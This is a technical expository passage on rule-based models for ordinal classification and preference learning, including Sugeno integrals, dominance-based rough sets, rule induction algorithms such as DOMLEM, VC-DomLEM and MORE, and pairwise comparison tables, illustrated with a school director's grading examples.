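Verdicts never get worse from left to right or from top to bottom, so the classification respects dominance and has the cancellation property. For example, a student with good mathematics and bad literature and a student with medium marks in both subjects both get the verdict "good". If they exchange mathematics marks, the first student's verdict drops to "bad", but the second's stays "good".

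The general construction would write one rule for each of the five good profiles, but two are enough. The only good profiles that dominate no other good profile are good mathematics with bad literature, and medium marks in both subjects. Every other good profile dominates at least one of these, so their rules cover all five:

- If mathematics is at least good, then the student is good.
- If mathematics is at least medium and literature is at least medium, then the student is good.

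The first rule needs no condition on literature, because every mark is at least bad. All students who match neither rule are bad.

The at-most rules come from the bad profiles that have no other bad profile above them. There are two: bad mathematics with good literature, and medium mathematics with bad literature. They give the rules "if mathematics is at most bad, then the student is bad" and "if mathematics is at most medium and literature is at most bad, then the student is bad". Students who match neither rule are good.

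The utilities come from a graph in which an arrow runs from one profile to another if the first dominates the second or has a better verdict. A profile's utility is the number of other profiles it can reach along the arrows. The profile with medium mathematics and good literature reaches the four bad profiles and the profile with two medium marks, so its utility is 5. The profile with two good marks reaches all eight others, so its utility is 8 (one diagram in the paper misprints this as 7). The lowest utility of any good profile is 4 and the highest of any bad profile is 2, so a threshold of 4 separates the verdicts.

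For the outranking description, either of the two profiles with utility 4 can serve as the reference profile. The outranking function subtracts 4 from the student's utility, and the student is good if the result is at least 0.

The size of the utilities has no meaning beyond this. A student with medium mathematics scores 5 with good literature and 4 with medium literature, but the director's verdicts never depend on whether the literature mark is good or medium, so the ranking of values in the proof would treat the two as tied. The three mathematics marks all have different effects. A bad mark always leads to the verdict "bad", a good one always leads to "good", and with a medium one the verdict depends on literature.

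### Outranking methods as rules

The equivalence allows analysts to translate existing methods into rules. ELECTRE TRI, the most studied outranking method for sorting, compares each alternative with a reference profile and adds up the weights of the attributes on which the alternative is at least as good. In an example by Bouyssou and Marchant, each of three attributes is rated 9, 10 or 11, and the profile has a 10 on all three. The first attribute has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. An alternative is satisfactory if the weights of the attributes on which it scores at least 10 add up to at least 2/3.

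The first attribute alone weighs 0.5, and so do the two lighter attributes together, which is below the threshold. An alternative therefore needs at least 10 on the first attribute and on one of the others. Two at-least rules, one for each lighter attribute, express this and select the same 16 of the 27 possible alternatives as the weights do. The rules also show that the exact weights don't matter. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with a threshold of 0.65 would give the same result.

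With more than two classes, the theorem needs a correction. Its third description requires nested reference profiles, so that the profile for each class is at least as good on every attribute as the profile for the class below. Bouyssou and Marchant show that this is not always possible if the profiles are themselves alternatives and every alternative outranks itself. Their counterexample has three attributes with two values each, here called high and low:

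| Class | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| 4 | High-high-high, low-high-high |
| 3 | High-low-high |
| 2 | High-high-low |
| 1 | The other four |

This classification has the cancellation property, since replacing low with high never lowers the class. Each profile outranks itself, so it must be in the class whose limit it marks or a higher one. All three profiles therefore come from the four alternatives in classes 2 to 4, and they must differ because each marks a different limit. The theorem requires the three profiles to be nested, with each dominating the next. But three of the four alternatives have a single low value, each on a different attribute, so none of these three dominates another, and at most two of the four can be nested.

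The other three descriptions remain equivalent, as does the outranking description if the nesting requirement is dropped. Bouyssou and Marchant also offer a repair that keeps the profiles nested by using a separate outranking relation for each class, with stricter relations for higher classes. A single profile can then be used for all the classes.

### Sugeno integrals and single-grade rules

Some scoring methods for ordinal ratings use no arithmetic. The best known is the Sugeno integral, which Michio Sugeno introduced in his 1974 doctoral thesis. It resembles an ordinary integral, but uses the maximum instead of the sum and the minimum instead of the product. *New directions in ordinal evaluation* (Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) surveys it.

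The method requires one ordered scale for all criteria and for the result. It also requires a capacity μ, which gives each set of criteria a level of importance on that same scale. The empty set has the lowest level, the full set has the highest, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its importance. The Sugeno integral of an alternative x is

S(x) = the maximum, over all sets A of criteria, of min(μ(A), the lowest rating of x on the criteria in A)

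Suppose the importance of mathematics alone is medium, that of literature alone is bad (the lowest level), and that of the two together is good. A student is good at mathematics and bad at literature. Mathematics alone contributes the lower of its importance (medium) and the student's rating (good), which is medium. Literature alone and the pair both contribute bad, because the student's lowest rating in each is bad. The student's result is the highest of these contributions, which is medium.

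A Sugeno integral is at least t exactly when some set of criteria has importance at least t and the alternative is rated at least t on every criterion in the set. Each set A with importance at least t therefore gives an at-least rule with the same grade in its conditions and conclusion: "if every criterion in A is at least t, then the alternative is at least t". The rule also holds for every grade below t, because A is important enough for those grades too. Dubois, Prade and Rico show in *Fuzzy integrals and if then rules* that one such rule per focal set is enough, where a focal set is more important than any of its proper subsets. For example, if criteria 1 and 3 together have importance 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and each alone has less, the rule is "if criteria 1 and 3 are both at least 4, then the result is at least 4".

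Theorem 2.4 by Słowiński and colleagues establishes the converse: a classification fits a Sugeno integral exactly when a suitable set of these single-grade rules describes it. Both are equivalent to a stronger version of the cancellation property. In the form that Bouyssou and Marchant use, for classes k and l with l ≤ k:

If (xᵢ, a) is in class k or higher and (yᵢ, b) is in class l or higher, then (xᵢ, b) is in class l or higher, or (zᵢ, a) is in class k or higher for every value zᵢ.

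Under this condition, an attribute's values fall into at most two groups for any given class: those that are high enough and those that are not. If xᵢ fails in combination with b where yᵢ succeeds, then xᵢ is in the lower group, so replacing it with another value in combination with a cannot make the result worse.

The director's nine verdicts violate this condition. Let xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ be medium, good and bad marks in mathematics, and let a and b be medium and bad marks in literature. The director judges (xᵢ, a) and (yᵢ, b) good, but (xᵢ, b) and (zᵢ, a) bad. These judgments distinguish three levels of mathematics for a single yes-or-no verdict. A finer common scale wouldn't help, because the verdict of a Sugeno integral depends only on whether each rating reaches the threshold.

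Słowiński and colleagues make the point with a larger example. The director now grades students in mathematics, physics and literature, and the verdict is bad, medium or good. Of the 27 profiles, the 15 with a bad mark in mathematics or physics are all bad. The other 12 are:

| Mathematics, physics | Literature: bad | Literature: medium | Literature: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, medium | Bad | Medium | Medium |
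| Good, medium | Medium | Good | Good |
| Medium, good | Medium | Good | Good |
| Good, good | Medium | Good | Good |

Five at-least rules reproduce the whole classification. One of them is "if mathematics is at least good and physics is at least medium, then the student is at least medium", which sets a different minimum grade for each subject. A Sugeno integral that uses the marks unchanged can only approximate the classification. If it gives mathematics and physics together medium importance, medium marks in both are enough for a medium rating, even if literature is bad. If it gives mathematics alone or physics alone enough importance, the mark in the other subject no longer matters. All three options give at least a medium rating to students whom the director judged bad.

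*Axiomatic characterization of a general utility function and its particular cases* (Greco, 2004) extends this type of equivalence to two more special cases, associative operators and the ordered weighted maximum. Each has its own cancellation property and its own restricted set of rules.

### A separate utility function for each attribute

Part of the difficulty comes from the common scale. A good mark in mathematics may be worth no more than a medium mark in physics, but a Sugeno integral that takes marks at face value treats equal words as equal achievements. Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making with Sugeno integrals*, drop this assumption. They give each attribute its own utility function φᵢ, which maps its values to the common scale without reversing their order, and then apply the Sugeno integral to the results:

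f(x) = S(φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ))

They call f a Sugeno utility functional. It can represent the mixed-grade rule above when that is the only rule. If φ maps a good mark in mathematics to medium and a medium one to bad, and leaves physics marks unchanged, the rule becomes "if both utilities are at least medium, then the student is at least medium".

The complete set of five rules is still not equivalent to a Sugeno utility functional. Couceiro and colleagues prove that a monotone function is a Sugeno utility functional exactly when it meets a condition on any two alternatives with the same value on one attribute. If changing that value to the worst one would lower the first alternative's result, and changing it to the best one would raise the second's, then the first alternative's result must not exceed the second's.

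Two students have medium marks in mathematics. The first also has good physics and medium literature and is rated "good", but would be rated "bad" with bad mathematics. The second has medium physics and bad literature and is rated "bad", but would be rated "medium" with good mathematics. The test requires the first student's rating to be no higher than the second's, but it is higher. The functional would have to treat a medium mark in mathematics as at least good to produce the first rating, and as bad to produce the second. The nine-profile example fails in the same way.

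Combining several functionals removes this limit. Each at-least rule can be written as a Sugeno utility functional in which φᵢ indicates whether attribute i meets the rule's threshold, and the capacity is nonzero only for sets that contain all of the rule's attributes. Taking the maximum of these functionals can represent any set of at-least rules. But using one functional per rule is no shorter than listing the rules, so *Learning rule sets and Sugeno integrals for monotonic classification problems* examines whether such functionals can represent large rule sets compactly.

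*A Conjoint Measurement Approach to the Discrete Sugeno Integral* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2009) splits the ranking version of the Sugeno condition into two parts. One part makes it possible to order the values on each attribute, and the other limits them to two groups for any given standard. If people in an experiment violate the combined condition, testing the parts separately shows whether threshold rules might still describe them, or whether even the order of values depends on the context.

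### The counterpart for pairwise preferences

Similar equivalences hold for pairwise models. *Preference representation by means of conjoint measurement and decision rule model* (Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński, 2002) relates rules about pairs of alternatives to a general numerical function that is neither additive nor transitive. Rules whose conclusion is that a is at least as good as b have conditions that set lower limits on how well a compares with b on particular criteria, while rules whose conclusion is that a is not at least as good as b have conditions that set upper limits.

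The cancellation property carries over if we replace "in class r or higher" with "at least as good as y". Here y and w are whole alternatives, and a and c are again combinations of values on the other attributes:

If (xᵢ, a) ≽ y and (zᵢ, c) ≽ w, then (zᵢ, a) ≽ y or (xᵢ, c) ≽ w.

Bouyssou and colleagues call this condition AC1 and note that it allows us to order the values on each attribute even if the preference is incomplete or intransitive. The condition is central to characterizing the preferences that are compatible with dominance.

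The rules for such a preference follow the same pattern as those for classes. Each comparison x ≽ y that the person accepts gives the rule "if a is at least as good as x on every criterion, and b is no better than y on any criterion, then a is at least as good as b". Since the preference is compatible with dominance, the person also accepts every comparison that the rule implies. Each comparison that the person rejects gives a mirror-image rule.

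Greco and colleagues express several established methods as rules, including lexicographic and majority comparisons and the outranking methods ELECTRE I and TACTIC. A majority comparison on three criteria needs three rules, one for each pair of criteria: if a is at least as good as b on both, then a is at least as good as b overall. A lexicographic comparison on price and then quality needs two rules, one for when a has the better price and one for when a is at least as good on both criteria. Lexicographic comparisons are transitive, but majority comparisons can produce cycles, so a preference that can be written as rules isn't necessarily transitive.

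### Are rules the most general model?

Słowiński and colleagues conclude that the rule model is the most general model they consider. Their theorem supports only part of this conclusion. At-least rules are more general than both Sugeno integrals and additive scores. For example, additive scores can't represent the policy of a school that admits students who do well in both mathematics and physics, or in both literature and history. A student strong only in the first pair and a student strong only in the second must each reach the threshold, while a student strong only in mathematics and literature and one strong only in physics and history must both fall short. But the two admitted students have the same combined total as the two rejected ones, so no assignment of points can satisfy all four requirements.

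However, rules are no more general than an unrestricted monotone utility function or outranking function, since all three are equivalent by the theorem. Rules can also represent verdicts that contradict dominance, if at-least and at-most rules together give some alternatives a range of classes. The same paper proves that a pair of utility functions can represent these ranges too.

The remaining advantage of rules is readability, which depends on how many there are. If a committee accepts any project that meets at least five of ten conditions, an additive score needs one point per condition and a threshold of 5. The same policy takes 252 at-least rules, one for every set of five conditions. The number of rules can be hard to see from a model's form. Bouyssou and colleagues analyse an extended version of ELECTRE TRI with three criteria, two reference profiles and ratings from 0 to 10 in steps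 of 0.5. It is equivalent to twelve at-least rules, one for each minimal acceptable alternative. With ratings in steps of 0.1, the same model needs 192 rules.

The theorem also doesn't cover learning from a sample, because it assumes that the person has already classified every possible alternative. Suppose the school director has classified only two kinds of student: those with two medium marks are good, and those with medium mathematics and bad literature are bad. There are 18 ways to sort the nine profiles into two non-empty classes that respect dominance, and six of them match both classifications. These six differ on students with good mathematics and bad literature, and on those with bad mathematics and medium or good literature. All six have the cancellation property, a utility function and a set of rules, so the theorem provides no basis for choosing among them.

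The director's verdicts on four profiles, the two minimal good ones and the two maximal bad ones, would determine all the others. But the questioner would have to know in advance which four to ask about. Bouyssou and colleagues use the same reasoning to measure how hard a model is to learn. Even if an oracle revealed the entire model, confirming it would require a verdict on every minimal acceptable alternative and every maximal unacceptable one. In their extended ELECTRE TRI example with the finer scale, that takes 192 questions about acceptable alternatives alone.

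## Inducing rules from examples sorted into ordered classes

When a person has classified only some of the alternatives, several rule sets usually fit the examples, and a rule induction algorithm must choose one. Most algorithms build one rule at a time and set aside the examples each new rule covers, a strategy called sequential covering. An at-least rule that accepts an alternative also accepts everything that dominates it, so these rules cannot fit examples that place a dominating alternative in a lower class than the one it dominates. Some algorithms separate these contradictory examples before learning, and others keep them but let the rest of the data outweigh them.

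### Sequential covering

The strategy goes back to AQ, a family of programs that Ryszard Michalski began developing in the 1960s. To learn at-least rules for the class "good", an algorithm treats the good alternatives as positive examples and all the others as counterexamples. It then follows these steps:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers everything.
2. Try every possible lower bound on every criterion, and add the one that scores best on some measure of quality.
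3. Repeat step 2 until the rule covers no counterexamples.
4. Delete any bound that the rule can do without.
5. Set aside the positive examples that the rule covers, and start a new rule for the rest.
6. When no positive examples remain, delete any rule whose examples the other rules already cover.

The school director's nine verdicts show how this works. In the original table, a student is good with a good mark in mathematics, or with at least medium marks in both mathematics and literature. The algorithm has four bounds to choose from at the start:

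| Bound | Good profiles covered | Bad profiles covered | Precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Mathematics at least medium | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Mathematics at least good | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Literature at least medium | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Literature at least good | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Precision is the share of good profiles among those the rule covers. If the algorithm maximizes precision, it picks "mathematics at least good", which completes the first rule. Two good profiles remain, both with medium mathematics. The best bound for them is "mathematics at least medium", and adding "literature at least medium" excludes the last bad profile. If the algorithm maximizes the difference between the numbers of good and bad profiles covered, it finds the same two rules in the opposite order.

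The measure used to choose conditions can also change the rules learned. Fürnkranz, Gamberger and Lavrač (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, give an example with 18 drivers, two of whom drive a family car. The best first condition is "has children", which raises precision from 2/18 to 2/8. Adding any of three further conditions raises precision to 1/2: being married, being male or having only primary education. The first two keep both family-car drivers, but the third keeps only one, so the algorithm would need another rule for the other driver. Subtracting the share of counterexamples covered from the share of positive examples covered favours the first two conditions, which each score 0.875, over the third, which scores 0.44.

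This kind of search is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step and never reconsiders it. According to *FRRI* (2024), greediness is also why QuickRules, a learner based on fuzzy rough sets, does not beat the best algorithms on accuracy, number of rules or rule length.

Ordinary rule learners separate each class from all the others. This doesn't work for at-least rules when students are classed as bad, medium or good, because good students would be counterexamples for "medium", and no lower bound can exclude them. The algorithm therefore learns at-least rules for "at least medium" and "at least good", and at-most rules for "at most medium" and "at most bad".

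Sequential covering also chooses one classification when the examples allow several. Suppose the director has judged only two kinds of student, rating those with medium marks in both mathematics and literature as good, and those with medium mathematics and bad literature as bad. Six classifications fit these verdicts. Sequential covering returns the rule "if literature is at least medium, then the student is good", which makes mathematics irrelevant. Both kinds of student have the same mark in mathematics, so a bound on it would exclude no counterexample, and the method leaves it out because it prefers short rules. Only further verdicts could confirm the rule.

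If some labels are wrong, a rule set that fits every example also fits the errors. Rules that cover few examples are especially unreliable. A rule that covers one positive example and a rule that covers 99 both have a precision of 1, but one counterexample would lower the first to 0.5 and the second only to 0.99. The Laplace estimate, which adds one imaginary positive example and one imaginary counterexample, gives the two rules 0.67 and 0.99 before any real counterexample appears. CN2, a program from 1989, discards rules whose apparent success could easily be due to chance, even if this leaves some examples without a rule.

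### Lower and upper approximations

The dominance-based rough set approach checks examples for contradictions before inducing any rules. Zdzisław Pawlak's original rough set theory, from 1982, only detects contradictions between examples with identical descriptions. *Decision Rule Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding/Making* (Słowiński, 2018) illustrates the problem with two students. One is good in mathematics, medium in physics and bad in literature, and is rated bad overall. The other has the same marks except for a medium in mathematics, but is rated medium overall. Since their marks differ, the original theory finds no contradiction and treats two rules as certain: "if mathematics is good and literature is bad, then the student is bad" and "if mathematics is medium and literature is bad, then the student is medium". Together, these rules lower a student's overall rating when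 the mathematics mark rises from medium to good.

The dominance-based version compares each example with two sets, its dominance cones. The positive cone D⁺(x) contains all examples that dominate x, and the negative cone D⁻(x) contains all examples that x dominates. Both include x itself. For the group "at least class t":

- The **lower approximation** contains every example x for which all of D⁺(x) is in class t or higher.
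- The **upper approximation** contains every example that dominates at least one example in class t or higher.
- The **boundary** contains the examples in the upper approximation but not in the lower one.

The definitions for "at most class t" are symmetric, with D⁻ in place of D⁺. Examples in a lower approximation certainly belong to the group, meaning that no other example contradicts their label through dominance.

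Suppose the director changes one verdict and now judges students with good mathematics and medium literature to be bad:

| Mathematics | Literature: bad | Literature: medium | Literature: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Medium | Bad | Good (boundary) | Good |
| Good | Good (boundary) | Bad (boundary) | Good |

The changed profile dominates two profiles classed as "good", one with good mathematics and bad literature and the other with medium marks in both subjects. All three now fall in the boundary. The lower approximation of "good" shrinks from five profiles to two, both with good literature and at least medium mathematics. The lower approximation of "bad" contains the other four profiles classed as "bad".

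The only certain rule that remains for "good" is "if mathematics is at least medium and literature is at least good, then the student is good". Both conditions are needed, because students with medium mathematics and bad literature are classed as "bad", as are students with bad mathematics and good literature. The change doesn't affect the at-most rules for "bad", which cover students with bad mathematics and students with at most medium mathematics and bad literature.

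No certain rule covers the three boundary profiles. A model that used only the at-least rule and classified everyone else as bad would put all three in the lower class, while one that used only the at-most rules would put them in the higher class. The dominance-based approach keeps both kinds of rule and adds approximate rules for the boundary, such as "if mathematics is at least good and literature is at most medium, then the student is bad or good".

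A range of classes can be useful when there are three classes, but with only two, the range "bad or good" includes every class. Słowiński and colleagues give an inconsistent version of the director's 27 verdicts on mathematics, physics and literature. In it, a student who is good at mathematics and bad at physics and literature is rated good overall, but a student with the same marks except a medium in physics is rated medium. Both students therefore fall in the range "medium or good". The rule "if mathematics is at least good, then the student is at least medium" covers both, so neither can be bad overall.

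The quality of classification is the share of examples that lie outside every boundary. It is 6/9 for the nine changed verdicts and 19/27 for the larger table. Analysts also use it to find criteria to drop. In an example by Słowiński with eight students and three subjects, the quality is 6/8. Dropping mathematics or physics alone leaves it unchanged, but dropping literature lowers it to 4/8. A reduct is a set of criteria that preserves the quality and from which no criterion can be removed without lowering it. Here the reducts are literature with mathematics and literature with physics.

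Słowiński and colleagues stress that the quality of classification doesn't measure how well the criteria predict new cases. Adding a criterion can't lower it, because dominance on more criteria is harder to achieve, so contradictions become rarer. Even a column of random numbers could therefore raise it.

### DOMLEM and VC-DomLEM

*An algorithm for induction of decision rules consistent with the dominance principle* (Greco, Matarazzo and colleagues) introduced DOMLEM, which applies sequential covering to these approximations. It produces a minimal set of rules, meaning that removing any rule would leave some example uncovered. *Sequential covering rule induction algorithm for variable consistency rough set approaches* (Błaszczyński, Słowiński and Szeląg, 2011) generalized the idea in VC-DomLEM, which can tolerate some contradictions.

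Contradictions are tolerated because a single label can empty a lower approximation. Suppose the director had kept the original verdicts but, perhaps by mistake, labelled students with good marks in both subjects "bad". That profile dominates all the others, so every profile labelled "good" would contradict it, and there would be no certain rule for "good". Szeląg (2019), in *Rule Models Discovery in Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, calls the strict definition too restrictive in practice.

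VC-DomLEM measures how much evidence there is against an example x in the group "at least class t":

ε(x) = number of counterexamples in D⁺(x) ÷ number of all counterexamples

The lower approximation then contains every example x in the group with ε(x) at most a chosen threshold. A rule's ε is the share of all counterexamples that the rule covers, and the same threshold applies.

With a threshold of 0, VC-DomLEM uses the strict lower approximation. In the table with the changed verdict, it must cover two certain good profiles, and it takes its bounds from their marks. "Mathematics at least good" and "literature at least good" each cover one of the five bad profiles, so both have ε = 0.2. The algorithm chooses the literature bound because it covers both certain profiles, while the mathematics bound covers only one. It then adds "mathematics at least medium", which excludes the remaining counterexample.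 Neither bound can be removed, so the result is the certain rule described above.

With a threshold of 0.2, all four profiles that the director judged good enter the lower approximation, since one bad profile out of five contradicts each of the two doubtful ones. The algorithm now also accepts the director's original two rules, each of which covers one bad profile. It finds the strict rule again, but the final pruning deletes it because the other two cover its profiles. The rules classify the student with good mathematics and medium literature as good, although the director called that student bad.

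Because ε divides by the number of all counterexamples, it never rises when an alternative improves. The better alternative has a smaller positive cone, and the denominator stays the same. The share of good profiles in the positive cone would be a more obvious measure, but it can fall when a student improves. It is 3/4 for a student with two medium marks and 1/2 for one with good mathematics and medium literature. The disadvantage of ε is that a low value doesn't guarantee high precision. With 1,000 counterexamples and a threshold of 0.01, a rule may cover ten counterexamples even if it covers only five positive examples.

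The basic method classifies a new alternative by combining the conclusions of all the rules that cover it. "At least medium" and "at most medium" together give "medium". The rules can conflict when no example resembles the new case. For example, one rule might classify everyone with good mathematics as good, while another classifies everyone with bad literature as bad. Słowiński describes a 2007 scoring scheme for such cases. For each class, it adds up the evidence from rules whose conclusions include the class, subtracts the evidence from rules that exclude it, and chooses the class with the highest total.

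Szeląg compared VC-DomLEM with six other classifiers on 12 data sets of 119 to 1,411 examples, using this kind of scoring. The main measure was mean absolute error, the average number of classes by which a prediction misses. VC-DomLEM had the best average rank, 2.04 out of 7, and the lowest error on seven data sets, including one tie. OSDL, another method that respects monotonicity, came second with an average rank of 3.25. It had the lowest error on four data sets, and VC-DomLEM came sixth on one of them. VC-DomLEM's advantage therefore depends considerably on the choice of data.

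### Boosted rules and best-fitting rule sets

Statistical learners start from a measure of total error and look for the rules that minimize it. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Słowiński, in *Ensemble of Decision Rules for Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, do this with boosting, which adds rules one at a time to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Their algorithm, MORE, turns a problem with K classes into K − 1 yes-or-no questions of the form "is this alternative in at least class k?". For each question it learns a weighted vote:

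f(x) = α₀ + α₁Φ₁(x) + … + α_MΦ_M(x)

Φₘ(x) is 1 if x meets the conditions of rule m and 0 otherwise. The answer is yes if f(x) is positive. Rules with a positive weight αₘ may contain only lower bounds, and rules with a negative weight only upper bounds, so improving x can never lower f(x).

The algorithm builds each rule by adding bounds as long as they reduce the error. It keeps the examples that the rule covers but changes their influence. With y = 1 for yes and y = −1 for no, the penalty for an example is 1/(1 + e^z), where z = y·f(x). This is close to 0 for a confident correct answer and close to 1 for a confident wrong one. An example's influence depends on the slope of the penalty, which is steepest at z = 0, where the ensemble is undecided. An example at z = −3, which the ensemble gets badly wrong, has less than a fifth of the influence of an undecided one. Dembczyński and colleagues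 write that each new rule concentrates on the examples that are hardest to classify, but this needs qualifying, because examples that many others contradict end up with little influence.

The separate questions can produce incompatible answers, such as "not at least medium" but "at least good". For each answer, the method then adds the size of f to the score of every class that answer allows, and it chooses the class with the highest total.

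MORE or a variant of it had the lowest error on six of eight data sets when tested against a support vector machine, a decision tree and AdaBoost, a standard boosting method. None of those three uses the order of the classes. The widest gap was on data about cars, where MORE's error was 0.05 and the support vector machine's and decision tree's were above 0.65. In Szeląg's experiment, the same two kinds of classifier had errors of 0.09 and 0.12 on a version of the car data, so much of that gap probably comes from how the tests of MORE were set up.

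Neither experiment compares MORE and VC-DomLEM directly, but five data sets appear in both. On these five, the errors of the support vector machines and of the decision trees each differ by at most 0.012 between the experiments, so a rough comparison is reasonable. MORE+ is the variant of MORE that first removes contradictory examples.

| Data set | VC-DomLEM | MORE | MORE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Den Bosch | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.130 |
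| Computer performance | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Breast cancer, Ljubljana | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| House prices, Windsor | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.504 |

Neither approach is clearly more accurate, but they differ in readability. MORE used 100 rules for each yes-or-no question, or 300 for four classes. Each rule is simple, but no single rule shows how the model will classify an alternative, because the other rules may outvote it. A single VC-DomLEM rule is enough to justify a conclusion unless another rule conflicts with it.

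The method of Brabant and colleagues (2020) in *Learning rule sets and Sugeno integrals for monotonic classification problems* searches for a set of rules that fits the training data optimally, while favouring short rules for readability. If every error counts the same, the single best fit to the director's changed verdicts is the original classification, with its two short rules. A classification that respects dominance contradicts one verdict if it calls the student with good mathematics and medium literature good. If it calls that student bad, it must also reject both doubtful good profiles, which contradicts two verdicts. An earlier method, in *Sugeno Integral for Rule-Based Ordinal Classification*, also takes rule length into account. It uses a model based on the Sugeno integral as an intermediate step, and its accuracy is competitive with that of other rule-based classifiers.

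Other learners for ordered classes include RULEM and ensembles of partially monotone rules, both cited in the survey *Monotonic classification* (2018). *FRRI*, a more recent general rule learner with similar aims, combines fuzzy and rough-set methods to produce small sets of short rules.

### Are contradictory examples information or noise?

Słowiński and colleagues want to keep contradictory examples because they can carry information, as the school committee's marks do. If a teacher wavers between "medium" and "good", a range covering both classes records that opinion better than either class alone.

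Much of machine learning assumes the opposite. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect large data sets to contain random errors, and consider a rule set overfitted if it explains all of them. They cite AQ, which built each rule around a single positive example and so had to learn a rule for the mistake if that example was mislabelled. CN2 avoided this by evaluating every condition on all the examples.

As a compromise, Dembczyński and colleagues use stochastic approximations in MORE+. They estimate the probability that each alternative is in class k or higher, requiring that this probability never fall when the alternative improves, and keep the alternatives whose probability reaches a chosen level. This brings the rough set approach close to isotonic regression, a statistical method for fitting monotone functions. Kotłowski (2008) also discusses isotonic regression among the existing approaches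 to the problem.

The director called two of the three boundary profiles good and one bad, but the bad one dominates the other two, so its probability of being good must be at least as high as theirs. Under this constraint, the likelihood is highest when all three have the same probability p. The likelihood of the three verdicts is then p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. If the required level is 2/3 or lower, all three profiles count as good, including the one the director called bad. If it is higher, only the two certain profiles count as good. Whether the director's exception counts as an error therefore depends on the required level, which the nine verdicts do not determine.

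In the experiments with MORE, removing contradictory examples at a level of 0.5 lowered the error on four data sets, raised it on two and left it unchanged on two. Dembczyński and colleagues conclude that the improvement is small, if there is any. One likely reason is that the boosted vote already gives contradictory examples little influence. The result is weak evidence about whether these examples carry information, since the error is averaged over test examples that contain contradictions of their own.

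With a single decision maker, the analyst can ask again. If the director reconsiders the student with good mathematics and medium literature and corrects the verdict, it was a slip, and the original two rules return. If the director stands by the verdict and explains that the student rarely came to class, the data lack a criterion. Once attendance is included, the student no longer dominates the two good students and the contradiction disappears. With thousands of anonymous judgments, the analyst can instead have some people judge the same alternatives twice to measure how often they contradict themselves. If judgments violate dominance much more often than that, this suggests a missing criterion, disagreement between people or a wrong assumption about which values are better.

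## Inducing rules from pairwise comparisons

Rule induction works in much the same way when people compare alternatives instead of sorting them. Each example is now an ordered pair (a, b), labeled by whether a is at least as good as b. The algorithm again separates consistent examples from contradictory ones and builds threshold rules by sequential covering. The definitions of dominance and of rule conditions have to change, because both must describe how two alternatives compare. The method that Szeląg and colleagues published in 2014 includes both new definitions.

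### The pairwise comparison table

A pairwise comparison table has one row for each compared pair, one column for each criterion and a last column for the person's judgment. For a cardinal criterion, the entry is the difference between the two values. Differences have no meaning on an ordinal scale, so for an ordinal criterion the entry contains both values.

Suppose a buyer judges cars by maximum speed and by comfort, which can be bad, medium or good. Car A reaches 210 km/h and has good comfort. Car B reaches 180 km/h and car C reaches 230 km/h, and both have medium comfort.

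| Pair | Speed difference (km/h) | Comfort | Is the first car at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | +30 | (good, medium) | Yes |
| (B, A) | −30 | (medium, good) | No |
| (A, C) | −20 | (good, medium) | Yes |
| (C, A) | +20 | (medium, good) | No |

The buyer may skip a pair or judge it in only one order. The method adds a row for each car paired with itself, labelled "yes". If the analyst is confident that the criteria are complete and that each has the correct direction of preference, every pair in which the first car dominates the second also gets a "yes", even if the buyer said otherwise. Here that would add the pair (C, B).

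An analyst can also derive the comparisons from a ranking or from ordered classes, by treating a as at least as good as b whenever a is placed no lower than b. Szeląg (2015) points out in *Application of the Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Ranking and Similarity-Based Classification* that comparisons derived this way are always transitive, while direct ones, such as the coffee drinker's, need not be.

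Earlier versions of the table needed more input from the analyst. In *Rough sets theory for multicriteria decision analysis* (2001), Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński described pairs by degrees of preference, such as weak or strong, on each cardinal criterion, so the analyst had to decide where each degree begins. Szeląg objects that these thresholds are model parameters, which example decisions were supposed to make unnecessary. The 2014 method uses the plain difference instead.

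### Dominance between pairs

One pair dominates another when its first alternative compares at least as favourably with its second on every criterion. If higher values are better, (a, b) dominates (c, d) when

- gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b) ≥ gᵢ(c) − gᵢ(d) on every cardinal criterion i, and
- gᵢ(a) ≥ gᵢ(c) and gᵢ(b) ≤ gᵢ(d) on every ordinal criterion i.

In the buyer's table, (A, B) dominates (A, C) because +30 is more than −20 and the comfort values are the same. Any two differences in speed can be compared, but two pairs of comfort values may not be comparable. For example, good against medium and medium against bad are each one step apart, but neither pair dominates the other because the steps may differ in size.

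A pair (a, b) dominates a pair (c, d) if a beats b by at least as much as c beats d on every criterion. Under the dominance principle for pairs, if (a, b) dominates (c, d) and c is at least as good as d, then a is at least as good as b. Ordinary dominance is a special case. If a dominates b, then (a, b) dominates (a, a), which the table labels "yes", so a must be at least as good as b.

When all criteria are ordinal, the principle is equivalent to compatibility with dominance as Bouyssou and Pirlot define it. For cardinal criteria it requires more, because equal differences must count equally anywhere on the scale. The student buying a sports car violates this, because they would pay an extra €1,000 to get from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds but not to get from 31 to 30.5. If the analyst treats acceleration as ordinal, the contradiction disappears, since neither pair of cars dominates the other. Szeląg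 and colleagues use subtraction for simplicity, but they also allow other measures of difference that never fall when a improves and never rise when b does.

### Measuring contradictions

Szeląg and colleagues illustrate the method with the finances of airlines. Each alternative is an airline in a particular year, described by five financial ratios, each given as both that year's value and a five-year average. The airlines' credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's place the alternatives in five ordered classes. Eleven alternatives serve as reference examples. Pairing each example with all eleven, including itself, gives 121 pairs. Of these, 73 are labeled "yes" (the first is in the same class as the second or a higher one) and 48 are labeled "no".

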